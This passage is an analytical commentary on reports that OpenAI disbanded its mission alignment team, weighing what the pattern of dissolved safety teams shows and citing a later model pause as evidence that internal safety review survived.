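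Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven members elsewhere, having already dissolved its Superalignment and AGI readiness teams. Critics can point to this pattern as evidence that OpenAI doesn't keep separate safety teams for long, and it is better evidence than any single reorganisation. It is weaker evidence of why OpenAI disbands them. The Next Web gave arguments for both splitting up safety work and centralising it. If OpenAI splits the work up, no single team sees every risk, but a central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on".

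The same article proposed judging the new arrangement by whether OpenAI announced its next pause or someone else discovered it. OpenAI announced one on 18 August, the day it denied disbanding the team, and in September Jain publicly defended the company's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Someone at OpenAI could evidently still stop a model, so the Preparedness team's work seems to have survived in some form. Neither decision shows why OpenAI reorganised the team, and "streamlining" and "deeper integration" both deserve little weight until the company releases a record from July.
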